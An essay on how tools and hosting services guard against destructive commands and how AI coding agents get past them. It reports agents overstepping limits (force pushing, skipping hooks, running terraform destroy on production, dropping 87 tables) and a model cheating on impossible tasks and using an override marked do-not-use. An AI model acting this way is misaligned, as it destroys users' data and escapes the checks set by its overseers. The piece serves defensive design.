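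This left a gap, because deleting a branch and then pushing a different version under the same name has the same effect as a force push. Krüger (2008), in *Introduce receive.denyDeletes*, closed the gap with a second setting, also off by default, that stops anyone from deleting a branch or tag by pushing. According to Git's guide to server configuration, deleting a branch when the setting is on requires removing its file on the server by hand. Krüger was also thinking of people without administrative access to the server, who could not use its reflog to undo a deletion.

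Both settings are in a configuration file on the server and apply to every branch. They would have saved Ben's commit, but they would also stop Ana from fixing a typo in a commit on a branch that only she uses. A team that tidies its commits before each review would probably want rules for particular branches instead.

### Hooks on the client and on the server

A hook is a program that git runs at a certain point, and many hooks can stop git by returning a non-zero exit code. Developers often use a `pre-commit` hook to check code before git records it. A `pre-push` hook receives the names of the branches in the push and their old and new commit IDs, so it could block a push that rewrites `main`.

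These hooks run on the client. The `--no-verify` option skips the `pre-commit`, `pre-merge-commit` and `commit-msg` hooks, and with `git push` it skips `pre-push`. The Cursor agent that force pushed without asking in January 2026 also added a similar flag. The `prepare-commit-msg` hook still runs with `--no-verify`, but Git's manual contains a warning against using it to replace `pre-commit`. All of these hooks are ordinary files, usually inside the clone, where an agent can normally edit them.

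`--no-verify` does not skip the server's own hooks. The `pre-receive` hook runs once for the whole push, and if it fails, the server updates nothing. The `update` hook runs once for each branch, and a failure blocks only that branch. If an agent pushes a rewritten `main` together with a new branch, `docs`, a `pre-receive` hook that forbids rewriting `main` rejects both branches, while an `update` hook with the same rule rejects `main` and accepts `docs`. In the second case the push partly succeeds, much as `rm` can refuse `/` and then delete the next operand, so the agent has to read all the output to find out what changed.

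The manual suggests using the `update` hook to protect selected branches from forced updates. The hook checks whether the new commit descends from the old one and fails if it doesn't. The server sends the hook's output to the client, so the administrator can write the refusal message. A message such as "Ask Ben before rewriting this branch" would help an agent more than a bare error, without giving it a flag to try.

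### GitHub's protected branches and rulesets

Most teams use a hosting service and never edit a git server's configuration. GitHub's *Protected branches and required status checks* (2015) announced a setting that blocks force pushes to a chosen branch and can also hold back changes until automated tests pass. An administrator has to create a rule for a repository, but each rule then blocks force pushes and deletion of the matching branches by default. Protecting branches in a private repository requires a paid plan.

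According to GitHub, a rule's restrictions don't apply to repository administrators by default. A setting called "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" removes this exemption. The exemption matters most to people who work alone, because a developer who creates a personal repository is its administrator, and an agent that uses the developer's login has the same rights. It's safest to assume that a rule with default settings won't stop that agent.

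Rulesets are GitHub's newer system, and GitHub's *Automatically migrate branch protection rules to repository rulesets* (2026) announced a button that converts old rules into them. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a new ruleset also blocks force pushes and deletion by default, but it applies to administrators unless somebody has authorised them to bypass it. Anyone who converts an old rule should therefore check which accounts can bypass the new one. A ruleset created from scratch with the form described in GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* starts as "Disabled" and does nothing until its author changes the status to "Active".

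Each ruleset has a bypass list, which can include roles, teams and apps. GitHub (2026) added individual users in May, including service accounts, which programs use instead of people. An entry on the list can permit different amounts:

- "Always allow" lets the account bypass the rules, including when it pushes directly.
- "For pull requests only" makes the account propose its change in a pull request, a page where others can review it. The account may then skip the rules and merge the change, but this leaves a clear record.
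- "Exempt", which GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced, skips the rules silently.

GitHub recommends exemptions for trusted automation that makes many changes. An AI agent is a poor candidate, because the server would not block its mistakes or create the usual prominent audit record. A team could exempt an agent by accident if it ran the agent under a service account that it had exempted years ago for a simple copying script.

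Rulesets help a careful agent because it can look up the rules before it pushes. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, anyone who can read a repository can view its active rulesets. If several rulesets apply to one branch, GitHub enforces the strictest version of each rule.

A rule covers only branches whose names match its pattern. Teams usually protect `main`, which leaves Ana and Ben's `feature` branch open to a force push. The pattern `*` also misses some branches. GitHub's asterisk doesn't match a slash, so a branch named `ana/feature` needs a longer pattern.

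Blocking force pushes also doesn't restrict what an ordinary push contains. An agent can push a commit that deletes every file in the project, and the server will accept it because the branch's history stays intact. The old files are easy to recover from that history. To keep such a commit off `main`, a team has to require a pull request and somebody else's approval.

### GitLab's defaults

GitLab, a rival hosting service, automatically protects the default branch of a new repository. According to GitLab's documentation for version 17.6, the standard protection level is "Fully protected", which lets maintainers push new commits but lets nobody force push. Maintainers rank one step below the project's owners.

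No git command can delete a protected branch on GitLab, according to GitLab's *Protected branches*. Maintainers and owners can still delete one on the website, after typing the branch's name, or through the API, the interface that programs use. They can also remove the protection, though on paid plans a company can restrict who may remove it.

When rules overlap, GitLab usually applies the most permissive one, whereas GitHub applies the strictest. In GitLab, the owner of a group of projects can set a rule that nobody can edit from inside a project. But a project's maintainer can create a looser rule for the same branch, which overrides the group's rule for most settings. The group owner could easily believe, mistakenly, that the strict rule holds in every project.

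| Guard | On for a new repository? | What it blocks | Who can get past it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Git's two `receive` settings | Only the force-push setting, and only with `--shared` | Force pushes and deletions on every branch | Anyone who can edit the server's files |
| GitHub branch protection rule | No | Force pushes to matching branches and their deletion | Administrators, unless a setting binds them |
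| GitHub ruleset | No | The same | Accounts on the bypass list, and administrators who edit the ruleset |
| GitLab protected branch | Yes, for the default branch | Force pushes, and deletion with git | Maintainers and owners who change the settings |

### A rule in the agent's own program

Some harnesses also have rules about force pushes. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as destructive. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* lists force pushes and remote branch deletions among the actions blocked unless the user has asked for that exact action. A request to "force-push this branch" counts as permission to force push, but a general request like "clean up the repo" doesn't.

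A git server can't make that distinction because it never receives the conversation. But the classifier is a client-side guard that covers only this agent in this mode, so another program with the same login can still force push. Developers can also add their own exceptions, which can override an organisation's ordinary blocking rules. An organisation that wants a firm rule can deny the action in centrally managed settings, which block it before the classifier runs.

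### Deletion protection and `prevent_destroy`

Cloud databases need their own safeguards because one request can delete the whole server, including its tables. Many companies manage them with Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources from descriptions in text files. Terraform keeps a state file that records which real resources match those descriptions. `terraform plan` lists the changes Terraform would make, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource recorded in the state file.

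AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offers deletion protection for databases and stores the setting as a property of each database. While the setting is on, AWS refuses to delete the database, whether the request comes from the website, the command line or Terraform. Terraform creates databases with this protection off unless its configuration files turn it on.

`prevent_destroy` is a client-side guard written as a line in the Terraform files. If a plan would destroy a resource that has this line, Terraform stops with an error.

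| Guard | Where the setting lives | First step to get past it | Second step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS deletion protection | In AWS, with the database | A request that turns protection off | A request to delete the database |
| `prevent_destroy` | In the project's text files | An edit that removes the line | `terraform destroy` |

A caller with enough permission can turn off deletion protection and then delete the database. The extra step still prevents people from deleting the wrong database by accident, because they have to name the database to turn off its protection.

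### How an agent destroyed a course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code ran `terraform destroy` on the live platform that held two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev published a detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and Rootly's later interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds some details.

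Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS. Claude advised keeping it in a separate Terraform project, but he added it to the course platform's existing setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He was using a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform behaved as if none of the platform existed and planned to build it all again. He expected five or six new resources but saw about a hundred. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it had already started creating them when he stopped it.

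He then told the agent to delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool. According to the interview, he also told it not to touch production and to show him a list first. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and told the agent about the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. Terraform's state now described the live platform.

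Some of the duplicates were hard to delete one by one. The agent proposed `terraform destroy`, explaining that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. That would have been good advice an hour earlier, but when Grigorev let the command run, it deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers. The automated backups disappeared too.

Fortune (2026) attributed the root cause to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing state file explains the duplicates, but the destroy command became dangerous only when the agent swapped the state files. Neither the agent nor Grigorev checked what the state contained before the command ran.

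Terraform normally asks for confirmation before it destroys anything, but Grigorev's timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step. He lists deletion protection among the things he enabled afterwards, so it was apparently off at the time. The agent therefore received no refusal, and the accident does not show how an agent reacts to one.

Around midnight Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill, and support staff replied in about 40 minutes. They confirmed that the database and all its snapshots were gone from his account, but they found a snapshot on their side that he couldn't see. AWS restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. In the interview Grigorev complained that AWS deletes a database's backups along with it, although he wrote in his first write-up that the request was to delete everything.

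He made several changes:

- He turned on AWS deletion protection and `prevent_destroy` for the database.
- He set up nightly backups outside both the database and Terraform's state.
- He had a program restore the latest backup each night and run a query on the copy.
- He moved the state file to online storage, so that it no longer depends on one laptop.
- He stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and now reviews each plan and runs it himself.

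`prevent_destroy` would probably have stopped this accident. The database was in the same Terraform project, so the destroy command would have failed with an error naming it. AWS's protection alone would have saved the database but not necessarily the servers around it. In either case, Grigorev would have learned from the error that Terraform was about to delete production, which he didn't know. He admits that somebody can still turn off both protections from the command line, but he values the friction they add.

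The independent backups are the most useful change, since they would survive even if an agent turned off every protection and deleted the database. Running the commands himself also helps, but only as long as he keeps reading the plans, and he says he is still overconfident about Terraform.

### The agent's credential

A server-side rule binds an agent only if the agent cannot edit the rule with its credential, the password or token it uses to log in. On GitHub, changing or deleting a repository's ruleset through the API requires a token with write permission for "Administration", according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rules*. Pushing code doesn't require that permission, so an agent without it can still push code but is bound by the ruleset, provided that its account isn't on the bypass list. If an agent needs administrative rights over one repository, the company can set the rule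 for the whole organisation instead, because nobody can edit an organisation's ruleset from the repository's settings, according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*.

The same approach works elsewhere. On GitLab, a team can give the agent the Developer role, which by default can't remove branch protection. On its own git server, the team can let the agent's account push but not log in and edit files. On AWS, the team can deny the agent's credential permission to delete databases or change their settings. An agent that both edits the Terraform files and runs Terraform can remove `prevent_destroy` itself. A team can prevent this by letting the agent only propose changes and having a separate system apply them after a person approves.

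Grigorev thinks serious projects should go further and give the agent no access to production. In the Rootly interview, he recalled a social media post about an agent that deleted files by other means after a rule blocked its `rm -rf` command. The story is second-hand, but it fits his view that blocking individual commands is weaker than limiting what an agent can reach. He would use separate AWS accounts for development and production if he had a team, but considers them excessive for one person.

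People who work alone are the least likely to meet the condition, because the login saved on their laptop is usually the owner's. An agent that runs as the same user can often use any credential stored there. Creating a restricted token takes a few minutes, but it achieves little if the agent can still read the owner's token.

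## Names of override flags and error messages that print the override

GitHub's error message for a rejected update to a protected branch doesn't mention an override flag because no flag would work. Most client-side guards do have an override, so their programmers have to name it and decide whether the error message should include it. Both choices depend on who will read the text, and programmers have mostly made them with human readers in mind.

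### What an alarming name is for

A name like `--yes-i-really-really-mean-it` slows down the person typing it, who may reconsider before finishing. A colleague skimming the script in review will also notice it much sooner than `-f`.

A long flag name doesn't slow an agent down as it does a person typing. It still makes the override easy to see, which could become more useful with agents because a monitoring program can search every command they run for a distinctive string. Searching for `-f` or `-y` works badly because those letters mean different things in different tools, and most of the matches are harmless commands.

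How alarming a name sounds is a poor guide to how much it unlocks:

| Override | What it permits | What else the caller needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceph's `--yes-i-really-really-mean-it` | Deleting one storage pool | The pool's name, twice, and a setting on the servers |
| pip's `--break-system-packages` | Installing into the operating system's copy of Python | Write access to that copy |
| apt's phrase "Yes, do as I say!" (until 2021) | Removing the essential packages in apt's list | Administrator rights |
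| Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | Running the session's commands without asking the user | Nothing |

Ceph stores data across many machines, and a pool is one section of that storage. Ceph's documentation gives the command for deleting a pool as `ceph osd pool delete`, followed by the pool's name twice and the override flag. Repeating the name catches a person's typing error, because few people make the same slip twice in a row.

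Requiring a pool's name twice doesn't catch a program's mistake in the name if the program fills in both copies from a single variable. *ceph: pool destroy* (Csapak, 2019), a patch for the server-management system Proxmox, shows code that does this and also supplies the override flag. The old code sent Ceph the alarming phrase as text, and the new code sends a field with the value `true`, so someone who deletes a pool through Proxmox never types the phrase. The container manager Incus also adds the flag automatically, according to *Unable to delete Ceph (rbd) storage if Ceph cluster prohibits OSD pool deletion*.

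A blog post, *Protecting your Ceph pools against removal or property changes*, raises the same worry by imagining somebody who has to explain that a typo in their Python code removed a 200 TB pool. The post suggested a stronger guard, and Ceph 0.94 introduced one, the setting `mon_allow_pool_delete`. When it is false, the monitors (the server programs that handle such requests) refuse to delete any pool, even with the flag. In a Red Hat bug report, a benchmark script routinely passed `--yes-i-really-really-mean-it`, but the monitors refused because of this setting.

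However, the monitors' refusal contains the name of the setting and the value that turns the guard off. Cuttins (2018), in *Cannot delete a pool*, got this error while trying to remove a test pool, ran a command to change the setting on all three monitors, and restarted them when they reported that the change might need it. An agent with the same administrator's account could do exactly that. In the Incus case, by contrast, the account had no permission to delete pools, and Ceph's answer was "access denied", with no next step to follow. (The user there didn't even want to delete the pool, only to make Incus stop listing it.)

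### Names that exaggerate and names that undersell

pip installs packages for the programming language Python. Many Linux distributions use Python for their own tools, and mark their copy with a file called `EXTERNALLY-MANAGED`. If pip finds that file, it refuses to install anything there. The usual message suggests the distribution's own package or a virtual environment, which is a separate folder of packages for one project, and then prints `--break-system-packages`.

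Despite its name, the `--break-system-packages` flag only lets pip install a library that may conflict with one the system's tools need. Often there is no conflict, and in a disposable container a conflict does little harm. Somebody who has used the flag fifty times without trouble will reasonably stop taking the name literally. pip also accepts the override as an environment variable, `PIP_BREAK_SYSTEM_PACKAGES=1`, which a person can set once and forget.

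A person usually types `--dangerously-skip-permissions` before the agent starts work, so a human does see the word "dangerously". But the name gives little idea of the flag's scope. It applies to every command the agent runs in that session, possibly hundreds, which makes it the broadest override in the table.

In *I let Claude Code run --dangerously-skip-permissions on my production DB*, a developer describes using the flag while the agent changed a database's structure. The developer thought the agent was working on a staging database, a copy used for testing, but a wrong setting had connected it to production. The change added a column, so no data was lost. The developer had taken the flag to mean "skip the annoying confirmation popups", and concluded afterwards that it removed the only point at which a person would see the command. A plainer name such as `--run-everything-without-asking`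 might have made that clearer than `dangerously` did.

Even an accurate flag name can fail to prevent a mistake, because it describes the operation and not the target. In *Accidental prisma migrate reset on production DB* (2026), a user of the hosting service Railway describes copying what looked like a demo project's database address but was the production address. About five minutes later, the user ran `prisma migrate reset --force --skip-seed`, and five minutes after that, `prisma db push --accept-data-loss`. All three flags do roughly what their names suggest, and losing the data in a demo database would have been acceptable. The user asked Railway about hidden snapshots and was otherwise preparing to rebuild the data from tax records, stored images and the payment company's history.

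### How a YouTuber removed the desktop

The best-known failure of an alarmingly worded override involved apt, which installs and removes software on Debian, Ubuntu and related Linux systems. Most packages need other packages, so apt's solver works out what to add or remove to satisfy a request. If that meant removing packages the system needs, apt used to ask the user to type "Yes, do as I say!"

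*It's Time More Linux Distros and DEs Become 'Linus-Proof'* (Prakash, 2021) describes what happened when Linus Sebastian, who runs the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips, tried to use Linux for a month in autumn 2021. He chose Pop!_OS, a distribution from the computer maker System76 with a good reputation for gaming, and tried to install Steam from its graphical software shop. When that failed, he ran `apt-get install` in a terminal. apt printed a long list of changes, a warning that he was about to do something potentially harmful, and the phrase to type to continue. He typed it, and apt removed the graphical desktop.

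Life in Tech's *The Linux Challenge* (2021) shows that the list of packages to remove included `pop-desktop`, `gdm3` and the Xorg display software. An experienced user would recognise those names, but Sebastian had asked apt to install a program and reasonably expected it to do that. In the video he reads the prompt as another installation step: "I have to type 'Yes, do as I say!' in order to install it."

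The underlying fault was in the packaging. Jeremy Soller, a System76 engineer, explained that the 32-bit version of one package had never reached the server that distributes Pop!_OS software (GamingOnLinux, 2021). Steam needed that version, so apt fell back to Ubuntu's older one, which conflicted with the Pop!_OS desktop.

In the comments under GamingOnLinux's *APT 2.3.12 package manager released, will no longer let you break everything* (2021), readers argued about who was to blame. Some thought that anybody who types such a phrase deserves the result. Others pointed out that the warning about essential packages was in the middle of a long block of white text, while the phrase to type was at the bottom, where people look. The second group has the better argument about the design, because the most prominent line on the screen was the instruction for overriding the safeguard.

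### What the developers changed

System76 patched its own copy of apt, and Soller then offered the same patch to Debian in *fix: Forbid breaking the system*, citing "prompt fatigue". Patched apt refuses to remove essential packages unless the file `/etc/apt/break-my-system` exists. The name is good, but if the user creates the file for one job and leaves it there, the protection stays off for every later job.

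apt's own developers made two changes, which Launchpad's *apt 2.3.12 source package in Ubuntu* (2021) dates to 17 November 2021. One replaced the typed phrase with a command-line flag, `--allow-remove-essential`. Klode (2021), in *Require argument to remove essential packages, do not prompt*, gives the whole reason in one line: "Let's make this one step harder." The new error says that removing essential packages isn't permitted and might break the system, and it doesn't include the flag.

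The other change got less attention but probably matters more. apt's solver no longer proposes removing essential packages to satisfy another request, because doing so leads to "situations where YouTubers end up removing their desktop", according to Debian's *Do not remove Essential/Protected due to dependencies*. With this change, Sebastian's command would have failed to install Steam but left his desktop working.

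Together the two changes come close to itemised approval. *apt install*, a draft manual page by an apt developer, explains that a user of `--allow-remove-essential` must also name each essential package to remove. Sebastian could have typed the old phrase without reading the list, but to get the same result under the new rule he would have had to write `pop-desktop` in a command that removes it. An agent would also have to name the packages, so the transcript would show their names in the agent's own command.

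Apt developer David Kalnischkies (2022) complained in *Please, minimize your build chroots* that critics had "practically bullied" the team into replacing the prompt with a "semi-hidden" flag because one video-maker had ignored the prompt. Gonzalez, in *apt-install*, made a build tool always pass `--allow-remove-essential`, reasoning that so many projects would need the flag that a separate setting would hardly reduce the risk. That is sensible for a tool that assembles system images from scratch, but its users no longer see the flag's name, so the name doesn't alert them to the risk.

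### Why tools print the way past

apt is unusual in leaving the override out. Many other tools print it:

| Tool | Reason for the refusal | Part of the message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GNU `rm` | The target is the root directory | "use --no-preserve-root to override this failsafe" |
| `git branch -d` | The branch has unmerged commits | "run 'git branch -D feature'" |
| MySQL Workbench | Safe updates are on | "toggle the option in Preferences -> SQL Editor and reconnect" |
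| Prisma before version 8 | No terminal to ask a question on | "Use --force to run this command without user interaction." |

Designers print the override in error messages because guards sometimes refuse valid commands, and a user with no way past the refusal is stuck. In da Costa's bug report, for example, Workbench wrongly refused a one-row deletion, and its message included instructions for turning the guard off. The MySQL server's own error has the same text about keys but not the instructions, so Workbench must have added them for its users.

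apt shows what happens otherwise. In September 2023 a Debian user called mirabilos needed to remove an essential package and found that the old phrase had gone. josch (2023), in *Bug#1052133*, replied that searching the `apt-get` manual for "essential" turns up the flag. mirabilos (2023), in the same thread, accepted this but recalled an earlier occasion when apt had sent users to the manual for a different option and the manual hadn't contained it.

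Printing the override in an error message does little harm when a mistake is easy to undo. Deleting an unmerged git branch removes only its name, and someone who notices soon can usually restore the branch from the commits still in the clone. A mistake with `--accept-data-loss` can do far more harm, but the message that prints it has much the same form as git's.

The flag in the message gives an agent its next command. Git fills in the branch's name, so the agent only has to copy the line. A person can copy it just as easily but, having typed the original command, may be startled by the refusal. To the agent, the flag is just a way to continue the task, and Xu and Wu's tests on less destructive errors suggest that models tend to follow such steps.

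Leaving the flag out of the error message offers limited protection against agents. `--allow-remove-essential` dates from apt 1.1 and appears in manuals and forum threads, so a model's training data probably included it. If not, the agent can read the manual with one command. The omission therefore inconveniences a person like mirabilos more than it hinders an agent.

### From one schema field to 87 dropped tables

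According to a report on the Claude Code issue tracker, an agent asked to change one field in a database schema dropped 87 tables from a live database. As Madden retells it, the agent escalated from a warning about the schema.

Madden presents this as an agent following the instructions in an error message, but doesn't list the commands. The way Prisma worked at the time narrows down which commands they could have been.

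Suppose the request was to add a required field, one that must have a value in every row. According to Prisma's *db push* documentation, the command fails if the table already has rows, because they have no value for the new field. The smallest fix is to give the field a default value in the schema file. Making the field optional would also work.

`--accept-data-loss` permits the destructive changes needed to make the database match the schema file. A change to one field would normally affect one table, so the flag alone doesn't easily explain 87 dropped tables. It could have dropped the others only if the schema file didn't mention them, perhaps because another program had created them.

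Older Prisma errors ended with "You may use `prisma migrate reset`", and `db push` had a `--force-reset` flag that emptied the database first. Emptying the database solves the agent's immediate problem, because a required field can be added to a table that has no rows. The next `db push` then succeeds with an exit code of zero. Resetting is ordinary on a developer's test database, and Prisma's walkthrough does it soon after the failed push.

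So the agent may have chosen a step that was correct for a test database but ruinous for this one. This is only an inference, but it suggests that removing `--force` from the message would have helped little, because the message would still have described a problem that a reset fixes. Recommending a default value would have given the agent a less destructive way to finish, and printing the database's address would have given it a reason to stop.

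### A variable name with a threat in it

Even a name that threatens dismissal does not always deter an agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case from before the model's release, when Anthropic's staff used several versions of it in their own work and reported anything surprising. The model used a feature of an internal tool in a clearly unsupported way, which required it to set an environment variable whose name included `DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED`.

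The card lists this among "reckless measures" that the model occasionally took to complete tasks. In another case, the model believed a process it had started was broken, and shut down all of the user's processes on that system instead of just that one. In a third, it took aggressive action in a git repository and destroyed the user's existing changes. Anthropic doesn't report any damage from the variable.

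One incident from hundreds of staff observations can't show how often alarming names fail, and nobody would have reported a case where the model read the name and left the variable alone. But the incident does show that a model can write out a warning and still use the override. The tool was internal, so the model is unlikely to have learned the variable from public manuals, as it might have learned `--force`. It presumably found the name, including the warning, somewhere in its working environment.

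The threat also suits a person better than a model. The variable's name reminds an employee that setting it could lead to an awkward conversation with a manager, but Claude can't be fired. The name did serve its other purpose, which was to let anyone reading the transcript see that something odd was going on, and someone at Anthropic evidently noticed.

Written prohibitions have some effect on models. In a separate test in the same card, Anthropic gave models coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of them with minimal instructions, and on 23% when the prompt told it not to cheat and to say if a task was unreasonable. For Opus 4.5, the rate fell from 55% to 35%. A flag's name could well have a smaller effect, because that prompt came from the user and offered an acceptable way to stop, and a flag's name doesn't. An experiment could test this by giving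 agents the same guard with a mild, alarming or meaningless flag name and counting the overrides.

### What else a refusal could contain

The most promising alternative to printing an override in an error message is printing a way to fix the underlying problem. pip's message suggests a virtual environment first, and an agent that follows the suggestion gets its package without changing the system's Python. Prisma 8's errors list the commands that create a missing migration (the file of steps for changing a database). Madden says that such a remedy is safe on both production and test databases, which is a good standard for any next step that a tool prints.

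An error message can suggest a repair instead of the override only if the tool can determine the right repair. After a rejected push, Git advises the user to pull, which is right if a colleague has added work but wrong if the user has amended a commit on purpose. Sometimes there is no repair to suggest. If an agent tries to empty the wrong database, it should stop, but the tool can't detect that the database is the wrong one.

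mirabilos proposed something more modest for apt, a second line that would send the user to the right entry in the manual. That costs a person a minute or so, provided that the entry exists. An agent can look it up almost at once, but what it finds is more than the bare flag. The entry josch quoted warns that the option "can potentially destroy your system!" and is only for very special situations. The agent may use the flag anyway, but it will have read the warning first.

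Klode closed Debian's *Bug#1052133* (2023) without adding the line because the flag was hidden deliberately. He had been toying with a small quiz instead, such as "To continue enter the result of 5 + 8". This would stop a person from pasting an answer without thinking, but an agent at a terminal could solve the sum, and the prompt would break scripts. Klode also considered an expert mode but rejected it because people would switch it on as soon as a YouTuber or a Reddit user told them to.

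A reader of GamingOnLinux suggested that apt print the command for reinstalling the desktop before asking for the phrase. That would have helped Sebastian, who could have written the command down. The suggestion works for software because users can always download another copy. A database tool could print a restore command only if it could locate a backup, though learning that no backup exists would also be useful.

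None of these messages would identify the target, which the Railway user and the owner of the 87 tables most needed to know. A tool could print the database's address and the number of rows at risk, and require the caller to repeat the address in the override, much as Ceph requires the pool's name. Scripts would need changing, and some would fill in the address automatically, as Proxmox does with the pool's name. An agent could also copy the address from the error. But the command would then contain the production database's address, so a person reviewing the command, or a program checking the address against a list of live databases, could catch the mistake before the command ran.

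## Commands run without a terminal

apt's old phrase and Terraform's request for confirmation are both prompts. The program prints a question and waits for somebody to type an answer, which works only if it has a terminal. Scripts, scheduled jobs and many agents run the same programs without one, and the program's author decides what happens to the question then.

### How a program checks for a terminal

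A program reads its input through a channel called standard input, which can be connected to a terminal, a file or another program. The program calls the function `isatty` to check whether the channel is connected to a terminal. The function returns 1 for a terminal and 0 for anything else, according to the Linux manual page *isatty(3)*.

A program's input can be connected to a terminal when its output is not. `rm` checks whether standard input is a terminal but prints its confirmation question on standard error. In a GNU bug report from January 2021, a user sent all of `rm`'s output to another program, and `rm` still asked its question because the keyboard was still connected. The user objected that nobody can answer a question they can't see, and that the command seems to hang.

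`isatty` also returns 1 for a pseudo-terminal, a software imitation of a terminal that a harness can create, so a result of 1 doesn't show that a person is present. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that runs ordinary commands without a terminal but gives background commands a pseudo-terminal. The same program could therefore ask for confirmation when OpenDev runs it in the background but not when OpenDev runs it as an ordinary command.

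Some agents work entirely through a terminal. *Terminal-World* (2026) reproduces the instructions for an agent called Terminus2, which sends keystrokes and by default waits one second before sending the next command. Terminus2 can answer a confirmation prompt itself. Because it sends commands in batches, it could send the `y` together with the command, before the prompt appears.

### Wait, assume, proceed or refuse

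When nobody can answer, a program that would normally ask a question has four options.

| What the program does | Example | Effect on the data | What the caller gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waits | git asking for a password in an unattended job | None | Nothing, until something stops the job |
| Takes the default answer | `rm -i` with empty input | The file stays | Exit code 0 |
| Proceeds | `rm` on a write-protected file | The file is gone | Exit code 0 |
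| Refuses | `terraform apply -input=false` | None | An error |

Git normally fails if it needs a password and has no terminal. But a job started over a remote login may have a terminal that nobody is watching, and git would then wait forever. Jeff King explained this problem in a 2014 patch that added an environment variable, `GIT_TERMINAL_PROMPT`. Setting it to 0 stops git from asking. Cutting off standard input isn't enough, and git still prompted one user who had tried it. In *disable interactive prompting*, King, signing as Peff, recommended the variable to that user and warned that the push fails if git needs a password and doesn't have one.

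A request for confirmation can hang in the same way as a password prompt, although a password prompt isn't a guard against destruction. For an agent, the wait usually ends at the harness's time limit. The shell tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) kills a command after 120 seconds by default and returns whatever it had printed by then. OpenDev's limit is 60 seconds without output. If the returned output ends with the unanswered question, the obvious fix is to add a flag that skips the question.

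`rm -i` prompts for confirmation even without a terminal and treats empty input as a no. It then keeps the file but reports success, as The Open Group's standard requires.

Plain `rm` does the opposite with a write-protected file. The standard gives the exact condition for asking:

`if ((NOT f_option) AND ((not_writable AND input_is_terminal) OR i_option))`

GNU's version follows the same rule, according to Arch Linux's *RM(1)*. Suppose somebody has made `ledger.csv` read-only to prevent accidental changes. At a terminal, `rm ledger.csv` asks before deleting it. If an agent runs the same command, without `-f`, in a harness that provides no terminal, `rm` deletes the file without asking. Making the file read-only doesn't prevent this, because deletion on Unix depends on the permissions of the directory.

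Terraform's `-input=false` option turns off all prompts, including the request for approval. According to *terraform apply command*, a manual page from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, Terraform then assumes the user doesn't want the changes and fails. Prisma's old check also refused to proceed when it had no terminal.

Of the four, only refusing both leaves the data intact and reports that to the caller. But automated jobs sometimes have to delete things, so a tool that refuses needs another way for them to confirm the deletion, nearly always a flag. Without a terminal, a guard that consists only of a prompt therefore either disappears, as with `rm`, or is replaced by a required flag.

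### How `-y` became routine

*An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization* (2020) traces the tension between the needs of people and scripts to the Bourne shell of 1977, which was meant to be both an interactive command interpreter and a scripting system. Programmers compromised by writing tools that ask questions by default and accept a flag that lets scripts skip them. jmmv.dev (2013) recommended options that turn off every prompt, either by supplying the answers or by assuming a default.

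`apt-get install -y` answers yes to the confirmation prompt, `npm init -y` accepts the suggested settings for a new JavaScript project, and `terraform apply -auto-approve` skips the approval of a plan. Each flag keeps a script from hanging. A person at Terraform's prompt sees the list of changes before answering, but someone who uses `-auto-approve` accepts the changes before Terraform has listed them. If the flag is in a script, that approval also covers whatever changes the script makes in later runs.

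HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends automatic approval only for non-critical infrastructure. An older version of HashiCorp's manual entry for `-auto-approve` doesn't mention deletions, but the current one warns about destructive operations and advises reviewing a plan first.

Tutorials and working scripts make the flag look more ordinary. Spacelift's *How to Use Terraform Apply with -Auto-Approve Flag* presents it as typical of scripts and automated pipelines, although it also advises caution in production. The pipeline log in Satish B's *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply with Github actions* (2026) contains `terraform apply -auto-approve tfplan`. Terraform ignores the flag when the command includes a saved plan, so somebody probably added it out of habit.

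An agent copies such scripts and tutorials, but it may also have direct instructions to avoid interactive prompts. Simon Willison (simonw) extracted the instructions for Google's Gemini CLI from its open-source code and posted them in *System prompt for Gemini CLI*. They include using non-interactive versions of commands where they exist, such as `npm init -y`, because interactive ones may hang. The training environments in *Endless Terminals* (2026) give the model only a few basic instructions, including one to use non-interactive flags. According to Bui, OpenDev's harness feeds a stream of `y` answers to `npm init` and `npx`, a command that runs JavaScript packages, so it answers any question before the model can read it.

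The advice to "use non-interactive flags" is sensible for `npm init`, where a wrong answer takes a minute to correct. But it also covers `-auto-approve`, so an agent that adds that flag on the first attempt may just be following its prompt.

Gemini CLI has its own confirmation step. Its instructions require the model to explain any command that changes the system, and the user then sees a confirmation dialogue. Moving the prompt from the tool to the harness can leave the user with less information. Terraform lists what it will destroy when it asks for approval, but a harness that asks before running `terraform apply -auto-approve` can show only the command and the model's explanation, because the list doesn't exist yet.

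### Dry runs

A preview gives the caller that list without needing a terminal. The usual option is `--dry-run`, or `-n`, which makes a program print what it would do without changing anything. clig.dev's *Command Line Interface Guidelines* give `git add` and the copying program `rsync` as examples, and recommend a dry run for moderately dangerous operations such as deleting a directory.

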